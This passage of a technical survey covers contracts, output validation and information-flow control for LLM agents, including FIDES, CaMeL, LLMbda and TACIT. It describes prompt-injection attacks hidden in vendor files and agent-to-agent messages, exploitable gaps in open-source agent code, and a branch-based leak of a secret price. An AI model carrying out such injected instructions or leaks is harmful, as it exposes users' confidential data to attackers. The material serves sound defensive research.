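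Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" later used such statements to divide responsibility between the caller and the function. The caller is responsible for *P* and the function for *Q*, so the caller can use the result without checking it again. Meyer's contracts also include invariants, which must hold before and after every operation. For the document agent, an invariant could be that the day's count of sent emails never exceeds 20.

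This works because the function's code fixes its behaviour, and a programmer can read the code to confirm that *Q* follows from *P*. A model offers no such assurance, and may return the price of one pump instead of ten even when the vendor's offer is a readable file. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a model call never holds by construction, but only where the surrounding program checks it.

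The postcondition also has to be looser, since two good summaries of the same offer may have no sentence in common. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) therefore defines a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer. Its preconditions list the evidence an answer needs and distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. If the database times out while the program is looking up earlier orders from the vendor, the program must not tell the model that there were none. The agent has to decline to answer or refer the question to a person. Song's case studies aren't controlled experiments, but ordinary code can enforce this rule with little overhead.

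### Requested, checked or impossible

Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance, according to what it would take to break a condition. The rule "email the summary only to Dana" could sit at any of them:

| Level | What the firm does | What can break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Tells the model to write only to Dana | A model error or a planted sentence |
| Code-checked | Compares the recipient with Dana's address from the login session and blocks any other | A bug in the comparison |
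| Capability-bound | Gives the model a tool that takes only the text, and has the program fill in Dana's address | Nothing, if the model has no other way to send email |

The last condition matters because a shell tool added later could restore the missing capability, although Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound rule doesn't fail at all.

Rules about meaning, such as fairness to the vendor, have to stay in the top row. The firm can only state them in the prompt and perhaps have a person or another model review the result.

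Compliance with a prompt-only rule can also change whenever the firm changes models. *ContractBench* (2026) tested 38 model variants on tasks where an agent had to respect conditions attached to tool results, such as an expiry time or a code it had to copy exactly. Across successive GPT versions, the success rate rose from 23% to 71%, fell to 49% and rose again to 75%. A firm that upgraded from the 71% version to the 49% version would have got worse compliance without changing its own code.

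### From a schema to a mask

Most contracts start with the form of the reply. A schema describes that form precisely enough for a program to check. For the price question, it could require JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with exactly two fields: `total`, a positive number, and `currency`, either `EUR` or `USD`. Schema validation runs after the model has finished:

1. The program parses the reply as JSON and rejects it if the parsing fails.
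2. It checks that both fields are present and that there are no others.
3. It checks each field's type and permitted values.
4. It passes the parsed values on, or rejects the reply and records the reason.

Asking for the format in the prompt makes rejections rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng in which rewording a request without changing its content could make a model revert to conversational prose, even at temperature zero.

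Constrained decoding prevents a malformed reply instead of rejecting it afterwards. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the software that runs the model can use a schema at this point:

1. Before the first reply, the software translates the schema into a text pattern and then into a finite-state machine, which tracks how much of the format the reply has completed.
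2. For each state of the machine, it lists the tokens that could continue a valid reply.
3. During the reply, it looks up the list for the current state and sets the logit of every other token to −∞.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities, samples a token and moves the machine to its next state.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and ℓ(*v*) is the logit of token *v*, the probability of an allowed token becomes

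*q*(*v*) = exp(ℓ(*v*)) / Σ exp(ℓ(*w*)), summed over all *w* in *A*

A disallowed token gets probability zero, because exp(−∞) = 0. Suppose the model is about to write the currency and gives "euro" a probability of 60%, "EUR" 30% and "USD" 10%. The mask removes "euro", and the other two rise proportionally, "EUR" to 75% and "USD" to 25%.

The software does the slow computation once per schema, so the mask adds little delay. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the finite-state method to Willard and Louf's 2023 work. It reports that a later engine, XGrammar, ran more than ten times faster than earlier ones.

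*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, not whether the reply finishes. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through an object, the JSON will be broken, so the program should still validate the reply.

A mask can also distort what the model was going to write. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking step by step is not, in general, the same as sampling valid replies in proportion to their original probabilities. The mask removes only tokens that make a valid ending impossible and does not account for how likely the remaining endings are. For example, if a field must be `approve` or `deny` and the model is about to write "approve only after legal review", the mask allows "approve" and blocks the rest, so the program receives an approval without the condition.

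*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another side effect. Some models request tools with special tags, which they cannot write when a JSON schema applies to the whole reply. The document agent could then return a well-formed price even though it could not open the offer.

### A valid address that is wrong

Suppose the schema for an email requires an address at the firm, and the model replies:

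```
{"to": "dana.reed@firm.example",
 "body": "The vendor offers ten pumps for €45,000."}
```

The reply gives the address of Dana Reed, who works in another department, instead of `dana@firm.example`, the address of the Dana who asked for the summary. Constrained decoding would still have allowed every token, because the reply is valid JSON, both fields have the right type, and the address matches the pattern.

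The program can catch the error by comparing the address with the one in the login session. It could also make the session's address the only value the schema permits, but then it might as well fill in the address itself. A schema guarantees correct content only where the program already has that content.

The program can't verify that the total price is correct. It can check that the number appears somewhere in the offer, which rules out invented figures but not other figures from the offer, such as the price of a single pump.

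Measurements show the same gap between valid format and correct content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (April 2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best model's field values were right 83.0% of the time for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. Newer models may well do better, but not because of the schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models, whose tool calls already had the right format.

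*The Constraint Tax* (2026) defines the "wrong-valid-schema rate" as the share of replies that satisfy the schema but fail the task. A firm that tracks only validity could record a 100% rate while its agent keeps writing to the wrong person. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately.

### What programs actually check

Weng and colleagues examined how well 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, meet such contracts. In the systems' 13.4 million lines of code, they found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

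A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so reading a program shows which checks it has but not which it needs. An analyst who reads the code first also tends to inherit its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore kept the two questions apart by giving four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, different material:

1. One agent read the call site in its context and described what the call was for, without copying its existing checks.
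2. Another saw only that description and derived the expected contract. It could include a condition only if a concrete failure would be possible without it, and if the condition rejected no legitimate behaviour.
3. Another saw only the code and listed the conditions it enforced.
4. The last compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the work and made 17,428 judgments in total. Those who reviewed the descriptions and expected contracts did not see the code either.

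Of the 917 separate model outputs the team traced, 48% either decided what the program did next or ran as code. In 73% of those cases, no person saw the output.

Only 5.3% of call sites satisfied their whole contract, although 82% have code checks both before and after the call. The programs enforce 78% of their existing conditions by checking them in code or withholding a capability, but 63% of the expected conditions were unmet. In most failures, the program checked the right property but only for some values or on some paths.

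The 5.3% adds less to the 63% than it seems to, because a typical contract had about four conditions. A program that met each with a probability of 37%, independently of the others, would meet all four only about 2% of the time. Comparing kinds of condition is more informative. Programs missed 72% of the expected conditions on replies but 62% of those that apply before a call, even though nearly all their existing checks on replies were in code. They mostly checked whether a reply parsed, and less often whether its content was admissible.

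The programs also did not protect important calls better. Call sites whose output reached control flow or execution met their whole contract 5.8% of the time.

Some of the neglected conditions would be easy to check. The team found 268 conditions on form that appeared only in programs' prompts. TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A few lines of code could count the indicators and compare their names with a list.

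### Ten recurring gaps

Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. The last column below counts the gaps where enforcing the missing condition would have blocked or narrowed a route to harm that the team judged technically exploitable.

| Pattern | Gaps | On an exploitable route |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls the model without checking the input | 330 | 3 |
| It accepts the reply's content unchecked | 253 | 20 |
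| It checks only part of the format | 249 | 11 |
| The prompt leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | 8 |
| An invalid reply leads to a default or passes as normal | 146 | 1 |
| The program runs a proposed action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 23 |
| A check covers the main path but not the others | 101 | 23 |
| The program alters the input or doesn't mark off untrusted text | 93 | 12 |
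| The model has more authority than the task needs | 90 | 10 |
| The prompt states a condition that code should check | 43 | 2 |

Unchecked input is the most common gap. For example, the document agent might ask the model to summarize an empty file. The number beside this gap is low partly because the security screening excluded gaps that arise before the model replies. An empty file may be of little use to an attacker, but it can still lead the model to invent a summary.

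STORM, a system that writes Wikipedia-like articles, has a weak check on the topics users submit. It asks a model whether the topic is appropriate and requests a reply of "Yes." or a "No" with a reason. The program then tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic after any other reply, including a lowercase "no" or "I can't help with that". Only a reply of exactly "Yes." should count as approval.

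Gemini CLI had a more elaborate gate with the same weakness. This optional feature used a model to check whether a proposed tool call complied with a security policy. The code returned "allow" on five of its six return paths, including when the reply was empty or unreadable and when the request failed. Two later guards would have blocked the call on an error, but the gate had already turned the error into an approval.

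### From gap to exploit

Most of the gaps are harmless to security. The team judged 290 of them technically exploitable, and for 114 of these the missing condition itself would have made a difference. The 114 gaps involved 60 distinct mechanisms, of which 38 worked when the team tried them. Two of the 38 needed no model, and the other 36 worked with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, is supposed to choose a tool from a list of candidates. In one test the list was empty, and in all five runs the model invented an identifier that matched a real tool and the program accepted it. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy engine correctly refused a click, but the code that performed the click never checked for a refusal.

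Weng and colleagues then patched each of the 38 mechanisms to enforce the missing condition in code. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original exploit in every case and a variant in 35 cases, but the team considered only 23 mechanisms completely closed. Most of the others needed judgement about meaning, a stronger sandbox or infrastructure that a patch couldn't supply. Existing tests could run for only 19 of the patched mechanisms. All of these passed, but it isn't known whether the other 19 patches broke anything.

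Among the mechanisms that didn't work, a missing check had no harmful effect in 15 of 22 cases because the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful value. A change of model could remove that protection.

The study has several limits. The expected contracts are reconstructions, and other analysts might demand more or less. The agent that described each call had read its code, so the description could reflect some of the code's assumptions. However, excluding the 48 descriptions that reviewers flagged for this changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. The study covers only open-source systems and one version of each. The attack tests used one substitute model and at most ten wordings, so they show that a mechanism can work but not how often it would work with the model a system normally uses.

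### Contracts that hold with a probability

A different approach treats a contract as a statement about how often an agent behaves well. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a contract as

*C* = (*P*, *I*, *G*, *R*)

where *P* contains preconditions, *I* invariants on the agent's state, *G* rules on its actions, and *R* recovery steps. Invariants and action rules can be hard or soft. One violation of a hard rule, such as "never reveal the price notes", breaks the contract. An agent may briefly violate a soft rule, such as "keep a professional tone", if it recovers in time.

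Bhardwaj's central definition is (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfaction. Given that the preconditions hold, an agent satisfies the contract over a session if

- with probability at least *p*, it meets every hard rule at every step
- with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − *δ*, that share is back to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

With *p* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 2, the agent can fail more than a tenth of its soft rules and still satisfy the contract if it recovers within two steps. It can also reveal the price notes in one session out of a hundred without breaching the contract. A hard check, by contrast, examines each email and blocks it if it breaks the rule, however rarely the agent misbehaves.

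The probabilistic definition suits rules that the agent can recover from. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, it complies throughout only 36.6% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%

The calculation assumes recovery is possible, which is reasonable for an overly casual draft but not for an email that has reached the vendor.

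In Bhardwaj's experiments, the software logged violations of hard rules but did not block them, so the reported 88–100% compliance with those rules measures how the models behaved. GPT-4o-mini judged each turn against 12 rules, and after a soft violation the software asked the agent's model to try once more. The comparison agents hadn't received the rules in their prompts, so the instructions alone could explain any improvement over them.

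The follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), states that a high certified reliability does not show whether any individual action was blocked. It also gives evidence against a common way of checking postconditions, which is to have a second copy of the same model review the first copy's work. In 6,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, two copies of Mistral Small 24B worked in sequence, and ordinary code scored both. At least one copy failed in 2,418 tasks, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. The first copy's mistakes could have caused some of this overlap by spoiling the second's input, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar overlap when the copies worked separately. The model is small and failed often, so the figure may not apply to leading models.

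Other contract systems aim for certainty. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that every execution satisfies the contract at every instant after it starts, whatever calls the agent requests. The theorem assumes that the system's models of its tools cover every state that execution can reach, including through outside events. The guarantee therefore depends on that assumption rather than on the agent's behaviour, and engineers can at least examine the assumption before they deploy the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to whole sequences of calls, with repeatable verdicts.

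### Trying again after a failed check

When a reply fails its postcondition, the program can ask for another. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, formalises the usual loop:

1. The model produces a reply.
2. A guard, which is a piece of fixed code, accepts it or returns a reason for rejecting it.
3. If the guard accepts the reply, the program moves to the next step of its work.
4. If not, the program stays where it is, adds the rejected reply and the reason to the model's input, and asks again.
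5. After a set number of attempts, the program stops and reports a failure.

If each attempt passes with probability at least *ε*, the chance that all *R* attempts fail is at most

(1 − *ε*)ᴿ

With *ε* = 0.8 and three attempts, the bound is 0.8%. It is useless for a model that can't do the task, since *ε* is then zero.

Thompson tested the loop on three programming tasks with small models, allowing three retries. Yi-Coder 9B went from 56% to 98% on writing a template engine, but this is weak evidence that feedback helped, because four independent attempts at 56% would succeed 96% of the time. StarCoder2 15B gives better evidence that the error messages helped, because it went from 0% to 66% on a password checker that required arithmetic with prime numbers. On a third task, retries didn't help Phi4-Mini, which went from 60% to 58%, or the smallest DeepSeek-Coder, which stayed at 0%.

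The formula bounds the chance of ending without an accepted reply, but not the chance of accepting a wrong one. Suppose that 60% of the model's prices are right, 4% are wrong but pass the check, and the guard rejects the other 36%. Allowing up to three independent attempts raises the chance of ending with a right price from 60% to 89%, but it also raises the chance of ending with a wrong one from 4% to 6%.

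Feedback can make this worse. If the model is told that the total doesn't occur in the offer, it may pick any number that does. The retry then passes the check without being any more likely to be right. A stricter check helps more than a fourth attempt. For example, the guard could require the model to quote the line containing the total, then confirm that the quotation is in the file.

The program can also repair a reply itself. Weng and colleagues found that repair was more common than validation. After the call, the systems had 557 conditions that extract or clean up the usable part of a reply, 479 that handle errors and retries, and 114 that compare values with a list or range.

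The program can safely remove stray formatting around a JSON object, but it should repair a value only when that value has one possible reading, and then run every check again on the result. For example, if the vendor's offer is in Italian and the model copies the total as "45.000", a conversion routine may read it as 45 euros instead of 45,000. The repaired reply satisfies the schema, and the order goes through without a manager's signature.

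## Provenance and information flow

A contract can require that a price appear in the vendor's offer, but it doesn't record what else the model had read when it wrote the reply. Without that information, the program can't determine whether the €48,000 in the email to Sam came from a notice to all staff or from the confidential price notes. It needs provenance, a record of the sources and earlier events that influenced a piece of data or an action.

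Information-flow control lets a program check provenance by rule. The program attaches labels to data as it enters the system, passes them on to anything it derives from that data, and checks them before an action. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics in 1976. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recent defences increasingly treat safe tool use as an information-flow problem, because an action can be harmful because of what influenced it, even when the content looks innocent.

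### Labels and how they combine

Costa and colleagues give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted data and U for untrusted data, which an attacker may have written. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

Labels have an order, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ and read as "ℓ₁ may flow to ℓ₂". Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable, so T ⊑ U, but untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required. Similarly, data may go into a document that fewer people can read, but not into one that more people can read.

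The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels:

(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (U if either *t* is U and otherwise T, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

The intersection keeps only people who may read both sources. Security researchers call a set of labels with such an order and join a lattice, though strictly a lattice also needs a meet (greatest lower bound).

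Suppose Dana's agent reads the vendor's offer and the price notes before it writes an email:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | T | Everyone |
| Vendor's offer | U | Dana, Sam, the vendor |
| Price notes | T | Dana, the purchasing manager |
| The email | U | Dana |

The program treats the email as untrusted because the offer is, and as secret because the notes are, even if the model used only one sentence from one of them. Nobody can trace precisely which parts of the input a model used, so the program assumes that all of it affected the output.

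Two rules cover most tool calls:

- **Trusted action:** the program allows a call only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, has the label T.
- **Permitted flow:** the program allows data to leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The email to Sam fails both rules. An email to Dana with the same text fails the trusted-action rule but passes the permitted-flow rule. The permitted-flow rule lets the vendor's text cause an email, but only to people who are allowed to read its contents.

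For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two rules to hold. The reasoning is that if nothing untrusted influenced the call, the user probably meant to share the data. This defends against attackers but not against mistakes. If the agent has read only the price notes and picks the wrong recipient, the email still goes out. A firm worried about such mistakes should require both rules.

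Labels on the whole conversation block harmless emails, such as one telling Sam the published figure, just as the Cedar rule about opened price notes does. Costa and colleagues mention a remedy from Siddiqui and colleagues, in which the program identifies the messages that influenced a reply and has the model write the reply again using only those messages. If the notes aren't among them, the new email doesn't need their label.

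All of this depends on somebody labelling the sources correctly. *APPA* (2026) makes gradual adoption easier by accepting tools that nobody has labelled yet. A classifier can label the data from these tools later, but only within a limit declared in advance, so a classifier error can't clear the data for every use.

### One model plans and another reads

Once the offer is in the conversation, everything the model writes is untrusted, and under the trusted-action rule the agent can do very little. The firm can avoid this by keeping the offer away from the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a design with three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes data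 between them under variable names.

For Dana's summary, the design works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the offer. The controller reads the file, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model proposes an email to Dana with `$VAR2` as its body. The controller inserts the text and sends the email.

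The vendor's planted sentence reaches only a model that can't send anything. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and then show it to the privileged model.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also persuade the user to copy and paste the text.

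The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data in them. Suppose Dana asks the agent to send the delivery schedule to the contact named in the offer. The quarantined model extracts the address from the offer, so an attacker who has altered the offer can supply a different address. The plan is still what Dana wanted, but the schedule goes to the attacker. To catch this, the program also has to keep labels on the variables.

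### How FIDES works

FIDES, the agent design of Costa and colleagues, combines the dual-model pattern with labels:

1. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. It shows the planning model any field that wouldn't make the conversation's label more restrictive, and replaces the others with variables. For the vendor's offer, the model might see the date the firm received it but not its text.
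2. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it.
3. It can also send a question about a variable to a quarantined model through a tool named `query_llm`. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of everything that went into the question.
4. If it needs to read a variable itself, it calls `inspect`. The conversation then takes on that variable's label.
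5. Before each tool call, the program fills in the variables and checks the labels of the call and its arguments. If the check fails, it blocks the call and informs the model.

A policy can treat the arguments differently. For Dana's summary, the firm can require the decision to send and the recipient's address to be trusted but allow an untrusted body. With the altered contact address, the program blocks the email because the recipient is untrusted.

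FIDES can also limit how much an attacker can convey through an answer. The planning model can restrict `query_llm` to a yes or no, which the program enforces by constrained decoding, and the label records this. A policy may then let an untrusted yes or no influence a trusted action. Suppose Dana asks the agent to book a meeting with Sam if the vendor's offer includes installation. The vendor's text can change whether the meeting happens but not who attends. A choice among *n* options gives an attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, but these bits add up across answers, so ten yes-or-no answers can let an attacker select any of 1,024 combinations.

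### What AgentDojo measured

Most of this research uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024). Its first version had 97 tasks and 629 security tests across four simulated environments. A security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as leaking the user's emails, and hides the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

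The benchmark's creators described their attacks as relatively simple. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds that such benchmarks lack dynamic, open-ended tasks, so completion rates may not carry over to real work.

In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. None succeeded against a basic agent with label checks but no hidden variables either. The checks therefore explain why no injections succeeded, while the variables help the agent remain useful.

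The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a firm has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

Without any attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
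| Basic, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, an agent with no protection completed an average of 84% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES and 42% for the basic agent with checks. A better model reduces the loss in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

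Some failures resulted from GPT-4o's mistakes. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels it didn't need, and the untrusted result then restricted what it could do. Other failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the policy forbids payments after the agent reads the file.

### CaMeL and agents that call other agents

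*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL has a planning model write the whole plan in advance as a Python program. The planning model sees only the user's request and tool descriptions. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources, and checks policies at each tool call. Untrusted text can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a step that the program doesn't contain.

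This guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, and its planning model wrote a program that also emailed the attacker.

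Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and the other carries data, which that model doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to several agents and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the difference. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often against the unprotected models.

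On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

### Noninterference and the branch not taken

Noninterference is the strongest property researchers aim for. For secrecy, it means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on data they aren't allowed to see. For integrity, it means that trusted results don't depend on untrusted inputs.

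Write *x* ∼ₙ *y* if the inputs *x* and *y* look the same to an observer who sees only data whose labels may flow to *n*. A program *P* satisfies noninterference if, for every level *n*,

*x* ∼ₙ *y* ⟹ *P*(*x*) ∼ₙ *P*(*y*)

For example, if the firm changes its top price from €48,000 to €40,000 and nothing else, everything the vendor sees must stay the same.

Secret information can leak even when copied data carries labels. A program can check whether the top price in a set of confidential notes exceeds €45,000 and, if it does, email the vendor the word "yes". The email contains no text from the notes but still reveals something about the price. CaMeL catches this simple case by treating everything inside the branch as secret.

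It misses a less direct version, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. The trick dates from a 1974 paper by Fenton. Adapted to the price notes, it looks like this:

```
accept = True
low = True
if top_price > 45000:
    low = False
if low:
    accept = False
if accept:
    send_email("sales@vendor.example", "yes")
```

If the top price is €48,000, the program sets `low` to false inside a branch that depends on the secret, so `low` becomes secret. The program then skips the line that would change `accept`, so `accept` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the top price is €40,000, the program skips the first branch, sets `accept` to false and sends nothing. In both runs, `accept` has a public label even though its value depends on the secret. The monitor raises labels only on lines that run, so it misses the leak caused by skipping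 a line.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference that rules out leaks through direct copying of secret data but not through the choice of branch. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Refusals can also reveal information, because anyone who learns that a check blocked an action learns something about the data the check used.

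### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such leaks. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, let the model read untrusted text in the copy, and then discard the copy. Programmers can therefore write the dual-model pattern themselves instead of depending on a fixed design. If a program tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops the run.

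Models are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that they lead to a visible result *q*. These may add up to less than one, because some runs stop early or never finish. The theorem states that there is an *ω*, with a total of at most one, such that for every *q*

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*)

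If every run finishes, this makes *μ* and *ν* equal, so the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the distance between them is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. For example, if 2% of runs on one input and 4% on the other fail to finish, the distance is at most 3 percentage points.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, and the proofs apply to the interpreter that actually calls the model. The guarantee requires correct labels on the sources and correct checks in the tools. The tools in their tests were simulations written in LLMbda, so the theorem doesn't yet cover a real mail server.

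Some tasks need untrusted data to count as trusted. LLMbda's `endorse` operation changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted. Declassification is the corresponding change for secrecy, and allows more people to read a piece of data. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can go in the subject line of the reply. The sender can influence which category appears but can't insert other text.

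Each endorsement is an explicit step in the program, so a reviewer can find it. A second theorem states that endorsing data can't cause secrets to leak. The theorem can't show that the endorsed data was trustworthy, and nothing in the language stops a planning model from endorsing too much.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model writes a plan, including any endorsements, and tries it out in an artificial environment. The program runs the plan on the task's data only after that, so untrusted text can't influence the plan. They ran 16 tasks with nine attacks each, three times with each of three models, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

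In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the runs were easy because the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. The other combinations account for 423 runs, so a fairer summary is two successes in 423.

Without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed its task in 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With only 16 different tasks, the difference between 36 and 32 means little, but the drop to 18 is large. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its lead over CaMeL with checks on. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from Randori, completed runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30.

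### Checking the code before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does most of its checking before the agent's code runs. The agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of making tool calls, and a compiler rejects unsafe programs. The right to use a file or a network connection is a capability, as in Hardy's proposal, and the compiler works out which capabilities each function can use. A function that can use none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message.

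TACIT puts secret text in a wrapper named `Classified`, and the agent's code can apply only pure functions to its contents. An agent could have a separate, trusted model summarise the price notes, but the summary would stay in the wrapper. If the agent printed the summary, its model would receive only asterisks, while the user's screen would show the text. The program with `low` and `accept` wouldn't compile if the top price were in the wrapper, because the agent's code couldn't use that price to decide whether to send an email.

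Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets, using planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets directly. In 131 trials each, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret that was in the wrapper. Without the wrapper, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. TACIT also blocked all but one injection in AgentDojo's standard tests.

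Writing code didn't make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. On τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover timing, which an agent could use to signal a secret, or outside programs that the agent starts. TACIT also does less than FIDES about untrusted text, which can still influence what the agent does as long as the resulting code stays within the agent's capabilities. If Dana's agent has a capability to email Sam, the vendor's planted sentence can cause it to send him an unwanted email.

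### The cost of following labels

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the files contain, as with "Summarise the offer and email it to me". "Do what my to-do list says" is data-dependent. Labels interfere most with data-dependent tasks, which make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

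Restrictive labels also tend to spread through a system, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They distributed random tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and measured the share of calls that introduced secret data or ran after the agent had received such data.

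Direct links between agents helped because secrets passed through fewer agents. With four sensitive calls per task, a design in which one orchestrator relays every message did about five percentage points worse than the ideal arrangement. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to declassify data. Their measure somewhat overstates the practical loss, since a policy may still allow a call that involves secret data.

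A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the program can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES:

- The planning model knows the labels and the policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them.
- It has to justify reading a hidden variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
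- It can ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each later call. For an email with ten things to do, this replaces ten approvals with one.

They tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
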